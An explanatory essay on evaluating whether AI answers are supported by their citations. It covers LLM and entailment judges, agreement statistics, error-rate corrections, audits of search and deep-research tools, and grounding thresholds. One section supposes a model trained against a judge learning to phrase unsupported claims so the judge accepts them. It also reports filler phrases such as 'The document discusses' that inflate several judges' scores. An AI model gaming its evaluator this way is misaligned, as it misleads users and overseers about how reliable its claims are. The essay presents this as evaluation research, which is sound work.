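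An entailment model, such as the judge in ALCE, takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second. It needs little enough compute to run on every sentence, but a yes-or-no verdict can't show partial support. Long sources are also difficult to handle, and one such model, AlignScore, splits the texts into pieces and combines the pieces' scores. Suppose an answer says that the Marlow Street bridge is older than the town's railway station. The county survey dates the bridge to 1931 and, forty pages later, dates the station to 1935. Neither passage implies the claim alone, so a judge that checks one piece at a time will probably reject it. The same can happen when the two dates are in different sources.

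Entailment models and similar specialized models may also rely on superficial cues. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) trained a simple classifier to predict whether people had marked a summary as faithful to its source, using only surface features such as how many word pairs and names the two texts shared. They then tested six automatic judges, and all of them did worse on the summaries that the classifier had confidently misclassified.

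A language model with a rubric can consider several passages together and distinguish partial from full support. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) evaluated systems that retrieve documents and write answers from them. It gave GPT-4o a statement and its cited passage and asked it to reply "Full Support", "Partial Support" or "No Support", without an explanation. "Partial Support" can mean that only one minor detail of a claim is unsupported, or that only one minor detail is supported.

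The judge doesn't always see the source. In the benchmark that Hwang and colleagues studied, the judge normally reads excerpts from the cited papers, but it can award half credit when a system provides only a paper's title.

Language models can also fill gaps in a source from their own knowledge. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with Wikipedia articles altered to support false claims. GPT-4o mini was supposed to score the claim supported by the article higher. It scored the unsupported claim higher 0.2% of the time with the original articles and 3.1% of the time with the altered ones, where the unsupported claim was true. Such a judge might reject the claim that the Marlow Street bridge opened in 1931, even though the survey says so, because it had learned the correct date, 1934.

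### The Reddit Answers audit

Reddit Answers is a search feature that answers questions using Reddit users' posts and comments, some of which it quotes. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) checked 2,000 claims from its answers with two judges: Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a model built to check claims against sources, and GPT-4o mini with a prompt.

Each judge compared every claim with three sets of evidence: the comments quoted in the answer, the comments listed as sources but not quoted, and the eight most similar comments from the retrieved threads that the answer did not show. MiniCheck found no support in any of the three sets for 28.8% of the claims, and GPT-4o mini found none for 11.0%. Both judged the same 8.7% unsupported, so 20.1% were unsupported according to MiniCheck alone and 2.3% according to GPT-4o mini alone.

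| | GPT-4o mini: supported | GPT-4o mini: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck: supported | 68.9% | 2.3% | 71.2% |
| MiniCheck: unsupported | 20.1% | 8.7% | 28.8% |
| Total | 89.0% | 11.0% | 100% |

The judges gave the same verdict on 77.6% of the claims (68.9% plus 8.7%). That sounds fairly good, but two judges who both accept most claims will agree often even if they choose at random. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

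$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. In the table, by chance, both judges would use the label "supported" 0.712 × 0.890 = 63.4% of the time and "unsupported" 0.288 × 0.110 = 3.2% of the time. So $p_e$ is about 66.5%, and κ is (77.6 − 66.5) / (100 − 66.5), or about 0.33. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

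Goyal and colleagues report a κ of 0.42 for the comments quoted in the answer and 0.09 for the retrieved comments that the answer did not show. They point out that automatic judges tend to disagree about heavily paraphrased claims and about claims whose support is spread over several passages, and Reddit Answers produces many claims of both kinds.

The κ of 0.09 is hard to interpret on its own, because κ can be low even when judges rarely differ. If two judges each accept 95% of claims and agree on 91%, κ is only about 0.05, since chance alone would give 90.5% agreement. A published κ is therefore much more useful with the full table of verdicts.

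Goyal and colleagues treat neither judge as correct and say the true rate cannot be identified from these measurements. It may fall outside the range from 8.7%, the share that both judges rejected, to 31.1%, the share that at least one rejected, because both judges may make the same mistake. The comparison between subjects is more reliable, since both judges found the highest share of unsupported claims in financial questions, at 37.5% and 13.5%.

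### Correcting a reported rate

If people check a sample of a judge's verdicts, their labels can be used to correct its score. In the VeriScore audit, the annotators confirmed 97% of the judge's "supported" labels and 65% of its "unsupported" labels, so 35% of the claims it rejected were in fact supported. If VeriScore reports that 80% of a model's claims are supported, the corrected figure is

$$0.8 \times 0.97 + 0.2 \times 0.35 = 84.6\%.$$

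The corrected figure is higher because VeriScore wrongly rejects claims much more often than it wrongly accepts them. But the 97% and 65% apply only to claims on which both annotators agreed. Amatya and colleagues also balanced their sample to contain similar numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and of relevant and irrelevant ones, proportions that ordinary answers don't have.

This calculation assumes that 35% of the rejected claims are supported whichever model is being tested, which is unlikely. If a model makes very few unsupported claims, most of the judge's rejections will be mistakes.

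*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) instead recommends a formula published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978. It uses the judge's sensitivity $q_1$, the share of supported claims that it accepts, and its specificity $q_0$, the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. If $\theta$ is the true share of supported claims, then the judge will accept a share

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

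The first term counts the supported claims that it correctly accepts, and the second counts the unsupported ones that it wrongly accepts. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

The agreement figures that Amatya and colleagues published imply that the judge has a sensitivity of about 81% and a specificity of about 93%. Correcting a reported support rate of 80% with those values gives 99%, not 84.6%.

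VeriScore accepted about 60% of the audited claims on which the annotators agreed, and both methods correct this to about 72%. The methods give different corrections for a score of 80% because they assume that different quantities stay constant. An operator who wants to correct a new model's score should therefore have people label a random sample of that model's accepted claims and another of its rejected claims. The first calculation then needs no error rates from an older audit.

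The Rogan–Gladen formula also needs sensitivity and specificity separately, but developers often publish only their average. MiniCheck's average was 77.4% on a standard benchmark. If both were 77.4% for Reddit Answers, MiniCheck would reject 22.6% of claims even if every claim was supported, and the 28.8% it reported as unsupported would correct to about 11%, almost exactly GPT-4o mini's figure. But if MiniCheck accepted 85% of supported claims (sensitivity) and rejected 70% of unsupported ones (specificity), the average would be nearly the same and the corrected figure would be about 25%.

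Small samples can make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a judge that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the human-labelled items included only three that were not in the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the formula becomes unstable when $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ is small, meaning the judge is only slightly better than guessing.

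A rate corrected for the judge's errors should come with an interval that reflects uncertainty about both the judge and the answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an example from a different task, in which GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of review comments were similar. On 164 pairs labelled by people, the model had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. To calculate each interval, the researchers resampled both the reviewed papers and the judge's error rates 10,000 times. They still had to assume that those error rates were constant across 65,704 pairs.

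### Optimizing against the judge

Sensitivity and specificity describe how a judge behaves on a particular mix of claims, and training a model against the judge changes that mix. Suppose 72% of a model's claims are supported, and the judge has VeriScore's sensitivity of 81% and specificity of 93%. The judge accepts 60% of the claims, and the formula correctly converts this back to 72%. A developer then rewards the model for claims that the judge accepts. The model learns to phrase unsupported claims so that the judge accepts half of them, which lowers specificity to 50%.

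The share of supported claims is still 72%, but the reported score is now also about 72%. Applying the old correction raises the score to 88%, which makes it less accurate, and detecting this error would require new human labels.

A little selection doesn't necessarily favor answers that fool the judge. When Gao and colleagues chose the best of four answers by automatic citation recall, human raters also preferred the citations in the chosen answers. Training applies far more pressure because it can reinforce a phrasing that fools the judge, even one the model rarely produced at first.

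Ramprasad and Wallace showed how simple such a phrasing can be. They looked for word pairs unusually common in summaries that automatic judges scored highly, and took the phrase "the document discusses" from these. They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary agreed with the document. Neither contains facts about the summary's subject, so adding them should not make the summary look better supported.

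With four of the judges (SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck), the phrases alone scored on average more than 0.2 higher than the original summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15. This was comparable to the increase from people correcting actual errors, and often larger than the score difference between summaries by small and large language models.

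Ramprasad and Wallace chose some more dramatic cases as illustrations. MiniCheck scored the claim that water has "structural memory" at 0.005. Adding the incomplete sentence "The document discusses" after the claim raised the score to 0.49. The incomplete sentence alone scored 0.98.

The added phrases barely affected GPT-4o mini, the prompted language model. Ramprasad and Wallace considered it the most robust of the six judges, apart from its tendency to rely on information from its training.

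These results are two years old, and a phrase that fools one model may not fool another. Goyal and colleagues still used a MiniCheck model in 2026, though not the version that Ramprasad and Wallace tested. In newer work, Amatya and colleagues also found a judge accepting things it shouldn't. VeriScore extracted bare song titles from a musician's biography and marked them as supported claims, and it credited near-identical claims separately.

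Current language models can agree closely with people when judging ordinary answers. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the judge in the Johns Hopkins study, gave the same label as each of two annotators on about nine in ten of the pairs they checked. But Zhang and colleagues had not trained the answering models against that judge, so the result doesn't show how accurately it would label answers from a model that had been rewarded for getting favorable labels from it.

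### Several judges, human checks and string matching

Using several judges helps most when their errors are independent. If two judges each wrongly accept 10% of unsupported claims and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 1% of those claims. If they make the same mistakes, both will accept 10%, the same as one judge alone.

There is some evidence that language models share their mistakes. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three language-model judges with three human annotators on analyses of European Court of Human Rights cases, testing legal reasoning rather than citations. On comprehensiveness, the models agreed with one another more than the annotators did (0.41 against 0.09 on a scale similar to κ), but their scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). Disagreement among the annotators probably explains some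 of that weak correlation, since it makes their average a noisy standard. Even so, agreement among the models was poor evidence that people would agree with them.

Hwang and colleagues reran their benchmark with six judges from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families. The judges' overall scores correlated strongly with one another, at 0.73 to 0.92, but each judge matched the experts' preferences between reports only 52% to 57% of the time. Combining different kinds of judge, as Goyal and colleagues did, is likely to expose more errors than adding another language model with the same prompt.

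Another response is to have people check a sample of the verdicts. The results vary considerably, as does the direction of the errors.

| Study | What the judge checked | Agreement with people | κ | Judge's tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Short quotations from medical guidelines | 89% and 91% (two annotators) | 0.81 and 0.86 | Slightly strict |
| Amatya and colleagues | Claims against web search results | 84%, where the annotators agreed | 0.65 | Strict |
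| Hwang and colleagues | Citations in research reports | 69% on recall, 75% on precision | Not given | Lenient |

An automatic score understates support if the judge is strict and overstates it if the judge is lenient, so an operator can't assume that the score is a safe lower bound. The judge's errors can also offset each other. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which shifted the overall rate by only four percentage points. A shift that small is fine for comparing systems, but a reader who relies on the label for one particular claim could be relying on any of the 24 wrong labels.

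Human checks are less independent if the annotators can see the judge's answer. In one part of the TREC evaluation, annotators started from GPT-4o's label and could change it. The recommender study's labelling form also showed the judge's verdict, and the study acknowledges that seeing the verdict pulls people towards it. Amatya and colleagues hid the automatic labels, which makes the agreement they found more convincing.

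The third response is to use a judge only where a program can't settle the question. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) checked the fields of bibliography entries, such as entry types and digital identifiers, that AI agents had generated. Exact or normalized text matching settled 94.1% of the fields. For a sample of the rest, a language-model judge agreed with a person 80.4% of the time (κ = 0.67). Much of the disagreement was about whether to give partial credit for related entry types or for identifiers of different versions of the same paper. Without those two kinds of field, κ rose to 0.84. The judge did not affect the ranking of the models, which stayed the same when the researchers counted only the fields settled by matching.

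Matching works equally well for checking that a quotation occurs in its source, and flattering text can't change the result. But matching can't determine whether the quotation supports the claim, which is where Claude Opus 5 lost most of its score in the Johns Hopkins study. A verified quotation still makes the judge's task easier, because the judge has only a sentence or two to read.

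## Why a supported claim can still be unreliable

Even if the judge made no mistakes and every claim marked as fully supported followed from its cited text, some of those claims would still be false, and others would be true but misleading. For example, the 1931 opening date for the Marlow Street bridge was copied correctly from a survey, but the survey had misprinted the date.

### From "supported" to "reliable"

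The judge's "supported" label justifies relying on a claim only if four premises are true.

1. The judge is right, and the cited text is enough to establish the claim.
2. The source is accurate.
3. The selection is fair, meaning that the evidence the answer leaves out would not change the conclusion.
4. The claim means in the answer what it meant in the source. A slogan or a line from a novel, for example, has not turned into a plain statement of fact.

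Citation coverage tests none of these premises, because it only counts footnotes. Citation recall, citation precision and the certified claim rate assume the first premise, because they are calculated from the judge's verdicts. They test the fourth only to the extent that the judge is given the context of both the claim and the cited text. In the Johns Hopkins study, the judge was given only short quotations, so it could not have detected any limit that the next paragraph of a guideline placed on the advice. None of these metrics tests whether the source is accurate or whether the selection is fair.

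If each of the four premises held for 95% of an answer's claims, independently of the others, all four would hold for only 81% of the claims. Some of the other 19% would still be true, but their citations would not be a good reason to believe them.

### GopherCite on TruthfulQA

The 2022 GopherCite paper stated early and clearly that supported claims need not be true. Menick and colleagues had raters assess the same answers to TruthfulQA questions in two ways. Some raters saw each answer with its quotation and judged whether the answer was plausible and supported. Others saw the answer without the quotation, next to the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether it was literally true.

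The raters found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% true. Even if every true answer was also plausible and supported, 36.9% of all the answers were plausible and supported but untrue, which is more than three in five of the plausible and supported answers.

The original Gopher model, which gave no evidence, scored higher on truth, at 31.0%. But it also gave more uninformative answers, which are rarely false. The two models gave almost the same share of answers that were both true and informative (21.2% for Gopher and 22.2% for GopherCite), so quoting evidence made little difference to truth. TruthfulQA's questions are designed to provoke false answers, so these rates don't apply to ordinary questions.

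Most of the errors that Menick and colleagues published are failures of the fourth premise. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that reports the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The quotations accurately describe a slogan and a plot. The raters marked both answers as supported, although their comments suggest they knew the answers weren't literally true.

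Menick and colleagues also identified a deeper problem, which is that requiring citations favours whatever people have written down. Hardly anyone has written that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model that must quote something has little to quote for the true answer. GopherCite did better when asked how much of the brain people use, because there are articles debunking the myth that it is only 10%. Requiring citations also works against some true claims, such as "No US president was ever an AI researcher", which would take a list of every president's occupations to support.

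### When the source is wrong

An answering model might detect errors in its sources because its training covered a great deal of other material. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models resist false evidence made to look credible.

Researchers had GPT-4.1 write false claims based on real news articles and several pieces of evidence for each claim. One copy of the model drafted the evidence, another looked for conflicts with well-known facts, and a third rewrote the text to remove them. Seven models then rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. The evidence raised their scores by 93% on average. For the false claims that were hardest to detect, GPT-5's average score was 1.94 without evidence and 3.91 with evidence rewritten over three rounds. Evidence from an earlier method, which a GPT-5 judge found less credible, did not raise GPT-5's score on these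 claims.

People may not do much better, since domain experts judged 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible. The size of the effect may not carry over to errors on the web, most of which don't come from a system built to deceive. But the experiment shows that a model's own knowledge is a weak safeguard against a well-written false source.

### When the selection favours one side

Suppose a council has five inspection reports on a bridge. Four recommend repairs and one recommends replacement. A user asks a chatbot why the council should replace the bridge, and the chatbot accurately summarizes the one report that recommends replacement, citing it after every sentence. Every claim is supported and the source contains no errors, but the user is left believing that the engineers generally want a new bridge.

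*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of one-sidedness in public AI search tools, including "deep research" modes, which search the web in many steps and write long reports. The researchers took 168 debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of contested issues, and worded them to favour one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for the question's implied position and one against.

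The researchers also had a language model check each relevant statement against all the sources the system listed. A statement counted as unsupported if none of them backed it. This part of the audit covered the debate questions and 135 others contributed by experts in various fields. The results are from August 2025.

| System | One-sided answers | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 12.5% |
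| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 74.6% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 58.9% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 53.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 90.2% |

GPT-5's deep research mode scored by far the best on support, yet more than half of its answers to debate questions gave only one side. If an operator published only the support score, readers would not know that the answers were often one-sided.

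These systems are more than a year old, and the exact figures should be treated with some caution. The judge's verdicts on support correlated only moderately with human labels (0.62, on 100 checks). The paper also reports 87.5% for three different measures of GPT-5's deep research mode, and gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in a table but 40.3% in the text. The test for one-sidedness is crude, because an answer can pass it with a single opposing sentence. A one-sided answer may also be right if the evidence points one way.

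A smaller experiment shows more directly that support scores can miss poor source selection. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026), a small model wrote cited briefs on 63 research questions, each taken from a real paper. The model was given either the papers in that paper's reference list or the results of a search of about a thousand documents. When it could read up to 1,500 characters of each source, 58.0% of its cited claims were supported with the reference list and 58.1% with the search results. But the briefs cited 60% of the papers in the reference lists in the first condition and only 40% in the second.

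With only 400 characters per source, the support rate was 36.7% for the authors' papers and 44.6% for the other condition. Choosing by support rate alone would therefore have favored the condition that missed more of the papers the authors considered relevant. The authors' choices may not have been fair either, so counting missed papers measures agreement with experts rather than balance.

### When the sources copy one another

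Suppose an answer cites a county survey, a local newspaper and a tourism website for the claim that a bridge opened in 1931. The newspaper took the date from the survey, and the website took it from the newspaper. A reader sees three sources that agree, but only the survey is evidence of when the bridge opened.

Suppose a source is nine times as likely to give 1931 if the bridge opened that year as if it didn't. A reader who starts at even odds should move to 9 to 1, or 90%, after reading one source that gives 1931. Three independent sources would raise the odds to $9^3$ to 1, or 729 to 1, which is about 99.9%. But if the second and third copied the first, the odds stay at 9 to 1.

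Citation precision gives full credit to all three footnotes because each source supports the claim on its own. DeepTRACE's source necessity metric comes closer to detecting the problem. It measures the share of listed sources that an answer needs to support its statements. Only one of the three sources is needed here, so source necessity would be about 33%. But it would be the same if three people had found the date independently in three archives, which would be much better evidence. To distinguish corroboration from copying, somebody has to trace where each source got the date.

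### When the citation came after the claim

A model may also produce a claim from memory and attach a citation afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, a paper on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model is given retrieved documents to answer from. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. A reader who checks the cited page can learn only whether the citation is correct.

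Wallat and colleagues therefore designed a test that changes the documents. They used Command R+, which Cohere had trained to answer from documents and cite them. For each question, the model received five retrieved passages and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers took a short cited phrase from that answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again. A phrase with no facts around it supports nothing, so a model that cites by content should ignore it.

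| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| One the model had judged relevant but had not cited | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The model evidently chose some citations by matching words on a page that looked relevant. However, the experiment doesn't fully support the paper's summary that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalized. The 57% is the share of doctored documents that the model cited. These documents had the answer pasted onto the end, which ordinary documents don't. The result also doesn't show that the answers came from memory, since the model could have taken them from the passages it originally cited and then cited the doctored ones too. Wallat and colleagues tested only one model, and they acknowledge that adding text may itself change how the model arrives at its answer.

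A system that writes an answer and then searches for a page to match it will tend to find one even if the answer is wrong, because common mistakes appear on many pages. A claim's origin therefore matters even when the cited page supports it, except to a reader who opens the page and finds an accurate and representative source.

Suppose 80% of a model's remembered claims are true, and a search finds an agreeing page for 95% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones. Then 86% of the cited claims will be true, only six points more than without citations. If the search found agreeing pages for just 10% of the false claims, the figure would be 97%. In both cases, the model could have perfect citation recall on the claims it cites. Web pages written to be cited would make the first case more common.

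### Errors that pass from agent to agent

Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents, each a model with its own instructions and tools. A searcher summarizes web pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. The "source" for a claim in the report may therefore be a summary of a summary.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) used 20 research questions to find where mistakes enter three open-source systems. They compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received, so an agent that accurately repeated an error in that material was not at fault. Besides outright hallucinations, they counted three kinds of citation mistake: relying on uncited material, leaving out citations altogether, and giving citations that don't cover everything in the sentence. They then traced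 each badly cited sentence in the final reports back to the agent that introduced the problem. These are the results for Nvidia's system, AI-Q.

| Agent | Sentences with a mistake | Share of the final report's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher (summaries of several pages) | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |

The orchestrator made mistakes less often than the other two agents but caused most of the errors readers would see, because many of the other agents' sentences never reach the report. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation mistakes, which make a claim harder to check but don't make it false. Hallucinations made up roughly 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, but 95% in TrajectoryKit, which runs a much smaller model at every stage.

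One error passed through all three stages in AI-Q. While summarizing news about a new US Space Force office, the searcher added that the office would put its tracking data into shared databases, a claim that appeared in none of the retrieved pages. The researcher repeated the claim with links to two of the articles, and the orchestrator repeated it in the final report with three links. A judge would find the sentence fully supported by the researcher's notes and would catch the error only by reading the articles, so the first premise can depend on which text the judge receives.

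Word-for-word extracts were much safer, but 3.8% of those in AI-Q and 6.4% of those in a system called MS-Agent had lost context needed to understand them correctly. When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator extracts instead of the researcher's notes, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. The standard error on each recall figure was about four points, so the true gain in recall could easily be smaller. The method for finding errors matched the final human label on only 76% of 50 sentences.

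### The case for support metrics

Support metrics were never meant to show that a claim is true. Menick and colleagues, for instance, described quoting as one tool to use alongside others. Combining support with other aspects of reliability in a single score would also make it harder to see what had gone wrong. A developer who sees a low support score knows to check the citations, whereas a low "reliability" score could result from bad sources, biased selection or an error by the judge.

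Support also makes it possible to find errors, whether or not readers often do. A reader who doubts the bridge's opening date can compare the survey with the council's records and discover the misprint. If the county publishes a correction, an operator can search for every answer that cited the survey. Without the citation, neither would know where to look.

Some evidence suggests that training a model to stay close to good sources also makes it more truthful. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) describes a version of Meta's Llama 2 that researchers rewarded for reproducing wording from high-quality text such as Wikipedia. Its answers on TruthfulQA became more truthful, even though the reward did not measure truth. The model also declined to answer somewhat more often, but that doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose too.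 GopherCite, which used whatever Google Search returned, showed no such improvement. Source quality is a plausible explanation for the difference, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it.

The other premises are much harder to test automatically. Menick and colleagues pointed out that no list of trusted sources would cover every claim people care about, and that even Wikipedia contains errors and bias. To deal with selective quotation, they suggested using a second model to look for evidence against each claim. In the bridge example, it might find the four reports recommending repairs.

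This defence works only if the operator keeps calling the claims "supported". An operator who reports that 95% of claims are "supported" is saying that the citations back them. Calling the same claims "reliable" also implies that the sources are accurate, that the selection is fair and that no meaning changed between the source and the output, and the operator may not have checked any of this.

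## How thresholds for tiers of reliability are set

An operator who wants to mark outputs as "verified" or "unsupported" needs a threshold, the score at which an output or system enters one of these tiers. The operator can apply a threshold to a single claim, a whole answer or a whole system, and the same number means something different in each case.

Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers with ten claims each, and a judge finds that 90 of the 100 claims have full support. Eight answers are fully supported, and the other two have only five supported claims each. The system as a whole meets a 90% threshold, but two answers fail if the operator applies that threshold to each answer. The system's figure would mislead anyone who gets one of those two answers, because half of the claims in it have no support. An answer can also pass with one unsupported claim, and only a threshold on each claim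 would show the reader which one it is.

An operator can set a numerical threshold by accepting a supplier's default, working it out from how bad a mistake would be, or calibrating it on labelled examples. The operator can also use a rule about what evidence each tier requires instead of a number.

### Default settings

Google sells a grounding check that compares an answer with up to 200 reference texts, called facts. According to Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the check gives the whole answer a support score from 0 to 1, roughly the share of its claims that the facts support. Each sentence counts as one claim, and a partly supported claim counts as unsupported. The check skips sentences that make no factual claim, such as "Here is what I found".

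A separate setting, the citation threshold, sets the minimum confidence the check needs to attach a citation to an individual claim. Google Cloud's *CheckGroundingSpec* reference page lists the default as 0.6. Lowering the threshold produces more but weaker citations, so an operator can increase citation coverage without changing the answer.

Google's examples use two short texts about the film *Titanic*. The answer "Titanic was directed by James Cameron. It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" gets a support score of 0.54. The first sentence gets a citation and the second does not, because Brad Pitt was not in the film. An operator who blocked answers scoring below 0.5 would let this answer through. In another example, the answer scores 0.99 even though the citation for "It was released in 1997" points to a text that doesn't give the year. That may be a slip in the documentation, since the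 other text gives the year.

The 0.6 is a point on the check's own confidence scale. It doesn't mean that 60% of the citations at that level are right. To find out what share are right, an operator would have to label a sample.

Amazon's equivalent, part of its Bedrock service for building on language models, applies its thresholds to whole responses. Bedrock gives each response one score for grounding in a source and another for relevance to the question, according to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*. The operator sets a minimum for each score, from 0 to 0.99, and can have Bedrock block any response that scores lower. AWS doesn't allow a threshold of 1 because it would block everything.

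AWS offers two versions of this check, Classic and Standard, which it calls tiers, although they are not tiers of reliability. Classic lowers the grounding score for any information that the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences, while Standard allows for reasoning and conversational phrasing. If the county survey lists 1931 as the year the Marlow Street bridge opened and an answer adds that the bridge turned 50 in 1981, Classic would probably lower the answer's score and Standard might not.

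A threshold of 0.7 is therefore a different test in each version. AWS suggests 0.7 as a starting point for conversational and reasoning uses on Standard, and it advises operators who switch versions to retest their thresholds on their own data. Classic is the default, and Bedrock resets a Standard check to Classic if an operator updates it through Amazon's API without naming the version. The check may then run with a threshold chosen for Standard.

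### The cost of a mistake

A threshold can also be based on how bad a mistake would be. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks lead models to guess. A right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so even a wild guess is worth making. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

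They propose adding an instruction to each question. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Answering is worthwhile if this is above 0, the score for "I don't know". Multiplying by $1-t$ gives

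$$p(1-t) - (1-p)t > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. The penalty is therefore exactly large enough to make $t$ the break-even point.

For $t = 0.75$, the penalty for a mistake is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The paper prints a penalty of 2, which is an error because it would put the break-even point at two thirds.) For $t = 0.9$, the penalty is 9 points. If a model has 80% confidence in an answer, its expected score for answering is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points at the first threshold, so it should answer. At the second threshold, the expected score is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$ point, so it should respond "I don't know".

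The rule also works in reverse. If a mistake does $c$ times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold should be $c/(1+c)$. Suppose the council wants the bridge's opening date for a bronze plaque, and a wrong date would do 19 times as much harm as a right one would do good. The chatbot should then give a date only if it is more than 95% sure. For a pub quiz, where a mistake might do about as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold would be 50%.

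Within one answer, errors in some claims can do more harm than errors in others, which is a reason to set a threshold for each claim. Kalai and colleagues agree that the penalty for an error would ideally reflect the real harm, but think this is impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. For benchmarks, they care more about stating the threshold than about choosing the right one. A model can adapt to any stated threshold, but if the penalty is secret, a model that often abstains will do better under some penalties and one that rarely abstains will do better under others.

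The derivation assumes that $p$ is the probability that the claim is true. A support score is not that probability, because a claim can be well supported by its source and still be false if the source has a misprint. The model's own confidence may also differ from that probability. Kalai and colleagues point to GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning but less closely afterwards.

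It is also hard to make a model follow a stated threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier training method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, failed to make a model behave differently at different targets. The paper proposes training the model to decide whether to answer at a given target, without an outside rule that converts its confidence into a decision.

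### Calibration on labelled examples

Conformal prediction can set a threshold without assuming that the confidence scores are accurate. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses it to delete doubtful claims from an answer until the remaining claims are probably all true.

1. Collect questions like the ones users will ask, and have the model answer them.
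2. Split each answer into claims and give each claim a confidence score. One way is to generate five more answers and count how many of them contain the claim.
3. Have people label each claim as true or not.
4. For each answer, find its safe cutoff, which is the lowest score such that every claim scoring at least that much is true.
5. Sort the safe cutoffs from low to high. With $n$ answers and an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, pick the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
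6. In each new answer, delete the claims that score below that cutoff, and merge the others into a text.

Suppose there are nine labelled answers with safe cutoffs of 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, and the operator accepts an error rate of 20%. The filter uses the cutoff in position $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, which is 0.70. If a new answer about the bridge gives the opening date with a score of 0.95, the architect with 0.80 and the cost with 0.60, the filter deletes only the cost.

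The new answer has a safe cutoff too, though nobody knows what it is. If the new question is exchangeable with the nine old ones, its cutoff is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten. In eight of those ten positions it is no higher than 0.70, and the filter then leaves only true claims. In general, the method guarantees

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{every remaining claim is true}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

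where the upper limit also requires that the merging step neither adds nor removes claims.

This threshold applies to whole answers and is strict, because a single false claim makes an answer fail. Mohri and Hashimoto tested it on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets. They labelled the claims themselves, using Google, because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels by crowd workers. The figures below are approximate.

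| Questions | Answers with no false claims, before | After | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25% | 80% | Half |
| Google search queries | 75% | 90% | A quarter |
| Maths problems | 75% | 90% | A tenth |

The deletions can remove a lot of information that a reader would want. When GPT-4 answered a question about John Estes, it listed four people of that name, including an American football player. The filtered version describes only Sleepy John Estes, a blues guitarist.

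The guarantee would hold even if the confidence scores were random, because bad scores only make the filter delete more. At the extreme, the filter deletes everything, and an empty answer contains no false claims. An operator who advertises a 95% guarantee should therefore also publish how much of each answer the filter keeps.

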